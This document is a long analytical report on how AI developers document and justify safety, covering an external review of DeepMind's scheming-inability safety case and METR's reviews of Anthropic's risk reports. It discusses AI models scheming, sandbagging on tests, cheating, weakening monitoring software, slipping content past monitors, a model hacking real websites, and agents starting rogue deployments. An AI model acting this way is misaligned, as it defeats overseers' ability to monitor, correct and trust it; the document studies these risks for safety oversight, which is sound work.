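People put off writing and updating documents partly because the work is tedious, which isn't an obstacle for AI models. The team that abandoned its data-description rule as too burdensome might have kept it if a model had drafted each entry and a person had only needed to correct it.

Checking documentation is already cheap enough that a developer could repeat it after every change to its system. Mamirov and colleagues built a tool that searches for a model's public documentation, has three language models rate each of 23 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and uses the majority rating. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total, or about a quarter of a cent for each topic rated.

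Mamirov and colleagues' system checks whether information is present, not whether it is true. It gave xAI a score of around 80%, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave the company 14 out of 100. Much of the difference must come from what each counts, since Mamirov and colleagues put more weight on safety topics. Still, a confident and detailed description of a filter that isn't running would get full marks. All three language models could make that mistake, so having them vote offers little protection.

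Simpler software can catch some kinds of outdated information. A 2022 study of outdated references looked for documents that mention code that no longer exists. This method would find a card that refers to a deleted script, but not one that gives the wrong threshold for a filter, because the filter still exists.

An AI model can also criticise a safety argument. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Mowshowitz notes that the review raised one of his own concerns, that Anthropic may end up training its models to do well on its alignment tests. But the assessment was about whether Anthropic's models, including Claude, might be misaligned, and a model that was hiding something would be a poor judge of that. Such a review is useful for the objections it raises, but it shouldn't reassure anyone if it raises none.

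AI can document only what it can observe or look up. It can read a configuration file and report that approvals are automatic at night, but if nobody recorded why, it may invent a plausible reason. Barrett and colleagues' warning about coherent documents applies here, because the invented reason would look just like a real one. An outside expert might waste days on it or, worse, accept it.

Longer documents could also cause problems. Mowshowitz, who had already skipped parts of the Fable 5 card, found the 186-page August report hard to get through too and apologised in advance for any errors. If AI makes it easy to write another hundred pages, developers will probably write them, and readers will fall further behind. A short list of changes since the last version would often help readers more than a longer document.

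The most promising use of automation is to tie each factual statement in a document to a measurement of the live system. A developer could publish how many messages its models answered each day and how many of those the filters scanned, instead of writing that filters screen all traffic. The two counts would have to come from separate records, because the flag that turned off Anthropic's filters for contractors also turned off the logging. With separate counts, someone might have noticed the missing messages in the first week instead of the eleventh month.

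## An outside review of a published safety case

An up-to-date document can still contain a bad argument, so someone has to check the argument step by step. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check of a case that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Participants in the RobotCorp trial started from the same case.

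### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind made the argument in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They considered three threats: a model might sabotage code, sabotage research or steer people into bad decisions. They argued that the model would need two abilities to cause severe harm in any of these ways. These are stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings, such as how the company monitors it.

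The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company.
2. An AI model working inside the company will face oversight at least as strong, so it would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm.
3. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on tests of stealth, and it mostly failed tests of situational awareness.
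5. The tests are similar enough to real scheming that a model which fails them lacks the abilities.
6. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it had bad goals.

If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause harm, DeepMind needs to show only that it lacks one of them, and the conclusion survives if half of the evidence turns out to be wrong. If one ability is sometimes enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both. The reviewers point out that a stealthy model with no situational awareness might get the information it needs from its instructions, and that a model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight.

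An argument from inability does have a big advantage. DeepMind did not have to show that Gemini's goals were good, which would have been much harder.

### How the review worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The team saw no confidential evidence, whereas METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

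They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. It requires an argument linking each claim to its evidence, and "side-claims" that justify each step. The hospital agent's safety case, for example, would have needed a side-claim that daytime tests also show what happens at night. Reviewers then look for defeaters, and a finished case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because the people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that it is right.

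Assurance 2.0 also measures the strength of evidence by how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without stealth would fail a test 95% of the time, and a stealthy model only 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the model lacks stealth, which is strong evidence. But if the test also requires long-term planning, a stealthy model that plans badly might fail 80% of the time. A failure would then be only about 1.2 times as likely without stealth, which is very weak evidence.

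The team gave its ratings in words because numbers would have been too subjective. The two members who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but did not find its results directly useful.

A review that took much less work might have found many of the same problems. Each team member first read the case alone, and their combined notes already contained many of the doubts that the team later developed. If the team had been in closer contact with DeepMind, it could have sent the case back at that point and asked for the missing information.

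### What the claim covered

DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". In another paper, the company had said that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they chose their own: more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

It was also unclear what system the claim was about. Staff might use Gemini with tools, stored memories, access to company code and software that lets it carry out long tasks. The reviewers described such a system as having 11 parts, including the people who assign its tasks and the procedure for shutting it down. DeepMind's tests covered only one part, the language model. The other parts could make up for abilities the model lacks. The model's instructions might include details of how the company works, for instance, and a series of harmless-looking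 actions might add up to something no monitor would notice.

DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not say whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake in Android could affect billions of people, so the evidence should be much stronger if the case covers all of Google.

DeepMind's main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader than the argument for it. The paper's abstract described such models as "almost certainly incapable", and most of the text dealt only with scheming. As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the argument depends on DeepMind's controls as well as on Gemini's weaknesses.

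This matters to anyone outside Google who wants to use the model because, as Barrett and colleagues point out in the RobotCorp trial, a customer gets the AI but not the oversight that made DeepMind's claim plausible. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply each model with a list of the conditions under which its safety claims hold, as makers of railway and car components do. They also expect that developers will no longer be able to argue that their most capable models are safe because they are incapable of causing harm.

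### Accidents as counterexamples

DeepMind's diagram of the argument included the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and gave "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses that may have exceeded $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market. In both cases, someone changed an important system and the usual checks did not stop the change, even though no stealth was involved.

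CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The two accidents make it doubtful that a model would need the stealth of a top human, although they do not show how much stealth it would need. DeepMind's argument was about deliberate sabotage, and a saboteur would have to know which mistake would cause a disaster, since most do little damage. But a capable model with access to the code could search for such a change, and would then only need to make it look like an ordinary mistake.

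The evidence on situational awareness had a similar weakness. DeepMind cited two papers to show that experts agree such awareness is necessary for severe harm. One, by Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't specify how much. The other also describes ways that AI systems can go wrong without situational awareness.

In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access. The agent changes some settings, a colleague approves the change, and the new settings cause a huge outage at Google Cloud. This could happen even if the agent had no bad goals and DeepMind's tests were completely accurate.

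### What the tests showed

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. The reviewers considered two of the stealth tests informative. In one, the model had to hide traces of something it had done, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. A third test depended so much on planning that failing it revealed little about stealth. The reviewers counted the other two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

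The reviewers counted the 11 tests of situational awareness as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without editing a configuration file. A model might also fail a test because it was bad at using tools, or because it saw the opportunity and chose not to take it.

| Claim | Support for the stealth claim | Support for the awareness claim |
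|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

DeepMind's conclusion depends on the bottom row. The results are decent evidence of how Gemini behaves in these tests, but a company deciding whether to let a model edit its code needs to know how the model would behave when editing that code.

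### The three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They did not try to show in any of them that Gemini would cause severe harm.

The first is about DeepMind's use of test results. A model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on the tests, and a model that has the awareness the tests are supposed to detect is the most likely to do this. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out.

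The same counter-case contains a more general objection to relying on behavioural tests. Where a failure could cause severe harm, safety engineers often want its probability to be around one in a billion. Even under ideal conditions, it would take about three billion consecutive tests without a failure to be 95% confident of that. This is a fair objection to relying on tests alone, but it applies to every AI developer, and DeepMind could not have answered it with better tests.

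The second counter-case is about human oversight. AI models can produce work faster than people can check it. Many copies of a model might also make the same mistake at once, which is unlikely with human employees. People who review the work may come to trust it too much or stop paying attention to warnings. If the model writes some of the monitoring software, it could weaken the oversight that DeepMind's argument depends on.

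The third counter-case is that a company needs to show that it develops and manages the product safely, in addition to testing it. Test results for one version may not apply to the next, and someone has to protect the testing software from the models it tests. The company also needs people who are competent to judge the evidence and have the authority to stop a release. DeepMind described some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers think a company with good procedures would have caught this before using the results as evidence of safety.

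### What safety engineers would expect

A month before the review came out, Feakins and colleagues made a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general. Engineers in older industries first list the hazards, or possible sources of harm. They then remove each hazard if they can, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. A named person or organisation decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators ask for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a company to stop adding safeguards when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

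Suppose the hazard is that a coding agent weakens the company's monitoring software. The company could remove this hazard by not letting the agent edit that software. If it needed the agent's help there, it could run a second monitor that the agent can't reach and require two people to approve each change. It would record all this in a hazard log, along with the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. Tests of the agent's stealth would still be useful, but the company could rely on them less.

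Feakins and colleagues admit that some methods will be hard to transfer. A standard risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and if the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to make the risk unacceptable. There are also no established industry standards for which safety requirements an AI company should meet. The process of listing hazards and dealing with each one would be much easier to copy than the numerical targets.

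Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued in 2025 that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that companies should publish risk reports instead. DeepMind's case partly supports his view, because the company listed serious doubts about its own argument and still concluded that the model could not cause severe harm. In a risk report, it could have kept the doubts and estimated the risk. Feakins and colleagues blame the way AI researchers have used safety cases, not the method itself.

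### What outsiders could and could not find

The reviewers praised DeepMind for presenting its argument clearly and releasing its tests, and called the case "unusually explicit" compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. Their appendix lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named. The other ten include some of the most important, such as the mismatch between the main claim and the evidence. Outsiders could find these only because DeepMind had written down each step. If it had published only the test scores and a statement that Gemini was safe, nobody could have shown that the comparison with human employees was a weak point.

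Other questions required documents that DeepMind had not published:

| Subject | What the reviewers found | What they could not find out |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The comparison with employees had little evidence behind it | How DeepMind actually oversees its models |
| Tests | Nine of the 11 awareness tests were very similar | How Gemini would do with the tools and memory that staff use |
| Hazards | Severe harm might not require stealth or awareness | Whether DeepMind had done its own detailed hazard analysis |
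| Purpose | Gemini's model card cited the safety case | Whether the case affected the decision to release the model |

DeepMind may have good answers to everything in the right-hand column, and it may have a hazard log that it didn't publish. The review therefore shows that the published case was incomplete, but the company's safety work may not have been.

The last row affects how harshly to judge the case. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision, while admitting that it might have been exploratory research, which seems more likely. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks, described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and did not link them to any criteria for accepting risk. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated this when it applied the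 same argument to a newer model. It is reasonable to criticise the paper for claiming that a model "could not" cause severe harm when the evidence was much weaker, though it would be unfair to expect a research paper to include a complete hazard log.

The review was also limited to reading and analysis. The team did not run DeepMind's tests, even though they were public. Nobody planted flaws in the case beforehand, as researchers do in auditing games, so we can't tell how many real problems the team missed or how many of its 20 defeaters DeepMind could have answered.

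### DeepMind's response

Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly, and the review is not known to have led to any change to Gemini. The review came out almost a year after the safety case, which DeepMind had expected to cover only immediate successors released within four months. Gemini 3 Pro had been out since November 2025, but the criticisms were still relevant because DeepMind had reused the argument for that model. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of 11 awareness tests and one of four stealth tests.

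Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, introduced a formal threshold for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches it, DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. The reviewers had complained that the original safety case contained no such judgement. The new policy appeared ten days before the date on their paper, but DeepMind had the chance to read a draft, so the review may have influenced the policy, though there is no public evidence that it did.

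DeepMind also began to publish evidence on whether Gemini tended to scheme. The reviewers had noted that the original case addressed only whether it could. In May 2026, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues published *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, in which they gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme while the models worked on Google's own research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when their instructions encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. Both lead researchers had worked on the original safety case. Their study came out a month after the review, so they had probably started it before the review was published.

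The reviewers worried that public criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases, and said they had tried to be constructive for that reason. The honeypot study shows that DeepMind was still willing to publish research on scheming, including some unflattering results. It is weaker evidence that DeepMind was still willing to publish safety cases, because a study of how models behave is harder to criticize than a claim that a model could not cause severe harm.

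## Repeated outside reviews of one developer's risk reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. That makes them a better test of whether a developer's later work improves after criticism than DeepMind's safety case, whose single review can't show this. For three of the reviews, METR also recorded how its objections changed after Anthropic revised the report or promised to.

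| Review published | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, a questionnaire, one staff interview | Checked for confidential information; changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one point |
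| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | The report, a confidential supplement, material from the March review | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the models of July 2026 | The internal report only | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact confidential information |

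Anthropic could in theory have used its veto to release only the reviews it liked. But it let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the two reports from early 2026, so people would have noticed if a review never appeared. A bigger limitation is that there is no similar company without reviews to compare Anthropic with, so it's hard to know which improvements Anthropic would have made anyway.

### A wrong answer about training

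In Anthropic's reports, sabotage means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates this risk as very low but not fully negligible. They published the report as practice for rules that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

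In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion and thought most of the reasoning was clear. It mainly doubted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing about it. That would be more likely if training had penalised the model for writing such things down.

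METR had sent Anthropic a questionnaire that covered this kind of training pressure, and Anthropic answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the amount may not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published more about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is one of the clearest cases of a developer learning about its own system from an outsider's question. Cotra criticizes questionnaires because they only reveal problems the reviewer already knows to ask about. In this case, METR knew what to ask, and Anthropic was willing to correct itself.

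METR could do little to check the answers independently, so a company that wanted to mislead it could probably have done so. METR planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account didn't differ substantially from the questionnaire. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into each new model.

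### What a returning reviewer noticed

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again agreed with the report's conclusion, this time that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR was less impressed by the reasoning than it had been in October, and had two major objections.

One concern was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Much of Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals came from artificial scenarios. METR expected the model to recognise many of them as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different software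 and checks for the two models.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch a dangerous new ability.

METR also asked Anthropic to restore an assumption that the 2026 report had left out. The 2025 report had said that its conclusion depended partly on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. If one did, a misaligned Claude might sabotage research at a company with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. The revised report that Anthropic sent on 3 March did not settle the point. Restoring the assumption would have taken one sentence, so perhaps Anthropic could no longer say that it was true.

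Confidential access also let METR rule out some false alarms. METR dropped three objections and downgraded a fourth after Anthropic sent it more information. For example, METR had wanted to know whether the model openly reasoned about cheating on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that the model generally did. A reader with only the published documents would still have had these objections.

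In the same correspondence, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had flaws nobody had caught.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

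METR's next review, in May 2026, covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had stopped being useful because the model did too well on them. The company therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But five had initially given a more worrying answer. As METR pointed out in March, the model's system card showed that three thought such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and wrote that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

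METR learned from its private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no. METR thought the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. A careful reader could have found the five worrying answers in the system card, but could not have learned about the missing one without access to the correspondence.

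The miscount made little difference to the total. The wording of the question was a much bigger problem, because the lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. The survey therefore could not show that the risk was very low.

Anthropic also messaged only the staff whose answers implied high risk, so it could correct misunderstandings that made the model look too capable, but not ones that made it look too weak. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading described capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of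 the conversations.

METR also raised an objection that no survey could have resolved. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR's objection was that progress could become dramatically faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the overall direction.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested Opus 4.6 was too weak to pose a greater risk, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

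### Just under a factor of 2

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the company as noticeably less confident in it because the best task-based tests were no longer very informative.

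Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October. They worked only from the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but had little way to check the evidence behind it. Anthropic's feedback led to small changes in the review but did not change its conclusions. The reviewers had started before Anthropic announced a new arrangement for outside evaluators, and they expected later reviews to have different terms.

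METR had far more access for the section on automated research. In November it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was about a very small difference. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration. The company must observe or expect AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just extra computing power, is the cause.

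In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR saw:

| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Below 2 | Just below 2 |
| Direction of likely error | Not given | More likely too high than too low |
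| Chance of exceeding 2 | Not given | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but left out how close that guess was to a factor of 2 and how uncertain it was. A reader of the public version couldn't distinguish a speed-up of 1.2 from one of 1.97. If the company privately thought there was a 40% chance that it had passed a factor of 2, "not yet" would still be its best guess, but it would be a poor warning.

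Anthropic also seems to have protected little by leaving the uncertainty out. A rival might learn something from detailed training metrics, but very little from hearing that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

Outsiders could not have found this gap by careful reading, because the public sentence was consistent with everything else they could see. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, by contrast, found its weaknesses by comparing the published argument with the published evidence. Here, someone had to read both versions and have permission to describe the difference. Even METR has to leave things out. In a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

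Anthropic's public statements moved closer to METR's view over the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an Anthropic system card in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and a later one put it at about 1.7. In the week that METR's review came out, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, thinks it has already done so. METR was working with Anthropic's staff during these months and may have influenced the company, but the models were also improving, and companies have legal reasons to mention risks in securities filings.

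### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic certainly changed its documents. In the pilot report, it stated that it had made edits in response to the reviews, and METR's lists of objections became shorter each time:

| Review | Significant issues, first version | Significant issues, later version | Minor issues, first version | Minor issues, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
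| March 2026 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The pilot review lasted about ten weeks and went through several drafts, and some issues in its final version were new. In March, Anthropic sent back a revised report six days after receiving METR's draft. The later figures for May depend on changes that METR expected Anthropic to make but had not yet seen in the public report.

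Most of the objections that disappeared were ones Anthropic could deal with by writing. In March, for instance, METR dropped its complaints that the report ignored some ways bad goals could arise in training and that it didn't spell out which abilities sabotage would require. METR kept its objection about evaluation awareness because answering it would have taken new experiments. In May, the expected corrections were to report the missing survey answer properly and to add the word "modest" to a description of the software improvements. METR's doubts about the survey itself remained because Anthropic couldn't go back and ask a better question about a model it had already released.

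METR's recommendations for future work are a better test of whether reviews change anything beyond the wording of the risk reports. Readers can trace some of these recommendations through later documents.

| What METR recommended | When | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Collect incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers | October 2025 | In August 2026, Anthropic found an overlooked incident while gathering transcripts for METR |
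| Test how well the monitoring works | October 2025, March 2026 | The August 2026 report has a section on evaluations of its monitoring |
| Monitor nearly all internal coding sessions, not 10% | March 2026 | Anthropic described extending monitoring to most other internal uses of AI agents |
| Develop tests that can show the limits of very capable models | October 2025, March 2026 | The best tests were still saturated in August 2026 |
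| Survey more staff | May 2026 | 18 people for Claude Mythos Preview in April, compared with 16 before |

The strongest evidence that outside review can affect what a developer does is an incident that Anthropic staff found while preparing material for METR. An earlier review of past records had found three hacks of real websites but missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found those transcripts in August, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

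Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic itself discovered the fourth incident because it had to prepare the records for an outsider, which supports the idea that explaining a system can be useful before anyone reads the explanation. The affected organisations also benefited because Anthropic notified them.

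The changes to monitoring are the closest to changes in a system. Anthropic listed evaluations of its automated monitoring in the contents of the August report, as METR had twice recommended. But METR's embedded assessor had also attacked the monitoring in March, and the summer's incidents would have been reason enough to improve it, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the improvement came from METR's written reviews.

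The survey method has improved slowly. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the sample as 18 people, two more than in the sample METR had already considered too small. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of objections only about two weeks before the card came out, which may have been too late to change the survey. The same summary describes a threshold that covers dramatic acceleration as well as full automation. This answers one of METR's objections, but the wording was probably settled before Anthropic received the list.

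The failure to find harder tests is more serious. METR warned in October 2025 that Anthropic would soon need ways to estimate the upper limit of the abilities of models that can work for tens or hundreds of hours. Four months later, the company was relying on the opinions of 16 employees. Ten months later, its best tests still couldn't show where the limits were. This may be partly because such tests are very hard to build. METR, which builds them for a living, faces the same problem. Still, Anthropic kept training more capable models while it lacked evidence of their limits.

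A company can also change a risk threshold when a model gets close to it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research between its February and August reports. That doesn't prove he is right, since METR had asked the company to consider a wider range of dangers. But it makes the reports harder to compare, because a reader has to check whether the model or the definition of the threshold has changed.

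### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

In both March and May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found significant flaws in the argument for that conclusion. In May, it thought the written case alone would not have convinced it.

METR graded a flaw "critical" if it was bad enough to make METR reject a report's main conclusion. It gave no flaw this grade in its October 2025, March 2026 or May 2026 reviews. In May it explained that, without evidence from outside the report, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and graded some issues critical if Anthropic couldn't provide enough. So the absence of critical issues partly reflects what METR knew from other sources.

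The pattern may have an innocent explanation, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. Opus 4.6 probably wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by automating research, regardless of what 16 employees thought. METR would have been wrong to call the risk high just because Anthropic had argued badly that it was low.

Another possible explanation is that METR depends on Anthropic for access, and criticising a survey is less likely to damage that relationship than saying publicly that a released model is dangerous. The Gujarat trial showed that auditors who rely on their clients may go easy on them. METR criticised Anthropic bluntly in May and disagreed with it about the threshold in November, so it wasn't just telling the company what it wanted to hear. But METR has not rejected any of Anthropic's overall ratings in a case where the evidence was close, so these reviews can't rule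 out some leniency.

METR relied heavily on outside evidence. In March, it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. How reassuring this is depends on how likely people are to notice an incident.

If people would notice an incident in 30% of months when a model is dangerous, the chance of three months without a noticed incident would be 0.7³, or about 34%, so three such months would be reasonable evidence that the model was safe. If people would notice an incident in only 5% of months, the chance would be about 86%, and the same three months would be very weak evidence of safety.

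The fourth cybersecurity incident suggests that the lower figure may sometimes be more realistic. When METR wrote its March review, an early version of the same model had already broken into a real system, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew. This shows that an incident can go unnoticed for about seven months at a company that is looking for such incidents. It isn't proof of bad goals, because it happened during a test and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation.

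A lack of public reports is better evidence about automated research, the subject of the May review, than about sabotage, which is meant to be hidden. A publicly available model that could replace the researchers in a whole field would have been hard to miss. METR's reliance on public experience was therefore more reasonable in May than in March.

The reports were more useful as a guide to what METR should check than as proof that the models were safe. METR could criticise the survey because Anthropic had said that it based its judgement mainly on the survey. If the company had published only the rating, METR would have had to guess where the evidence was weak. Anthropic had also written down its assumptions in 2025, which made it possible to notice that one of them had disappeared in 2026.

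But if a reviewer accepts the conclusion every time, the developer has less reason to gather better evidence. METR could make its approval more demanding by judging separately how risky the model is and whether the developer knew enough when it made its decision. In May, the answer to the second question would apparently have been no. Months of uneventful public use can show that releasing Opus 4.6 turned out well, but nobody had that information when it was released.

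A model that stays inside the company, like Model 2, may never have a record of public use. In November, METR had extensive internal data to use instead and could still call the risk low. An outside expert without access to that data would have had to decide whether to trust METR.

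## Assessors working inside AI companies

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR responded to arguments the company had already written. METR has also run investigations in which it chose the question and asked companies for the evidence. These investigations grew out of a plan in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. Such an assessment can cover models that only the company's staff use, like Anthropic's Model 2, and how the company monitors them.

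### Four companies and a questionnaire

METR's Frontier Risk Report was the first of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each also provided confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of the confidential facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

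METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to shut down.

METR had access to the models as well as the companies' answers, so it could check some of what the companies said. All four said that their models did not reason in a hidden internal code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of how well models performed on four benchmarks when they could not write out their reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models relied on ordinary language for hard tasks, so people who monitor that language have a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. Nobody could have learned this about unreleased models from public documents.

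Other answers were harder to check. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, but this did not rule out doing so by accident. Google later disclosed one such accident in a small experimental run, and Anthropic had already had to correct an answer to METR about training pressure in 2025.

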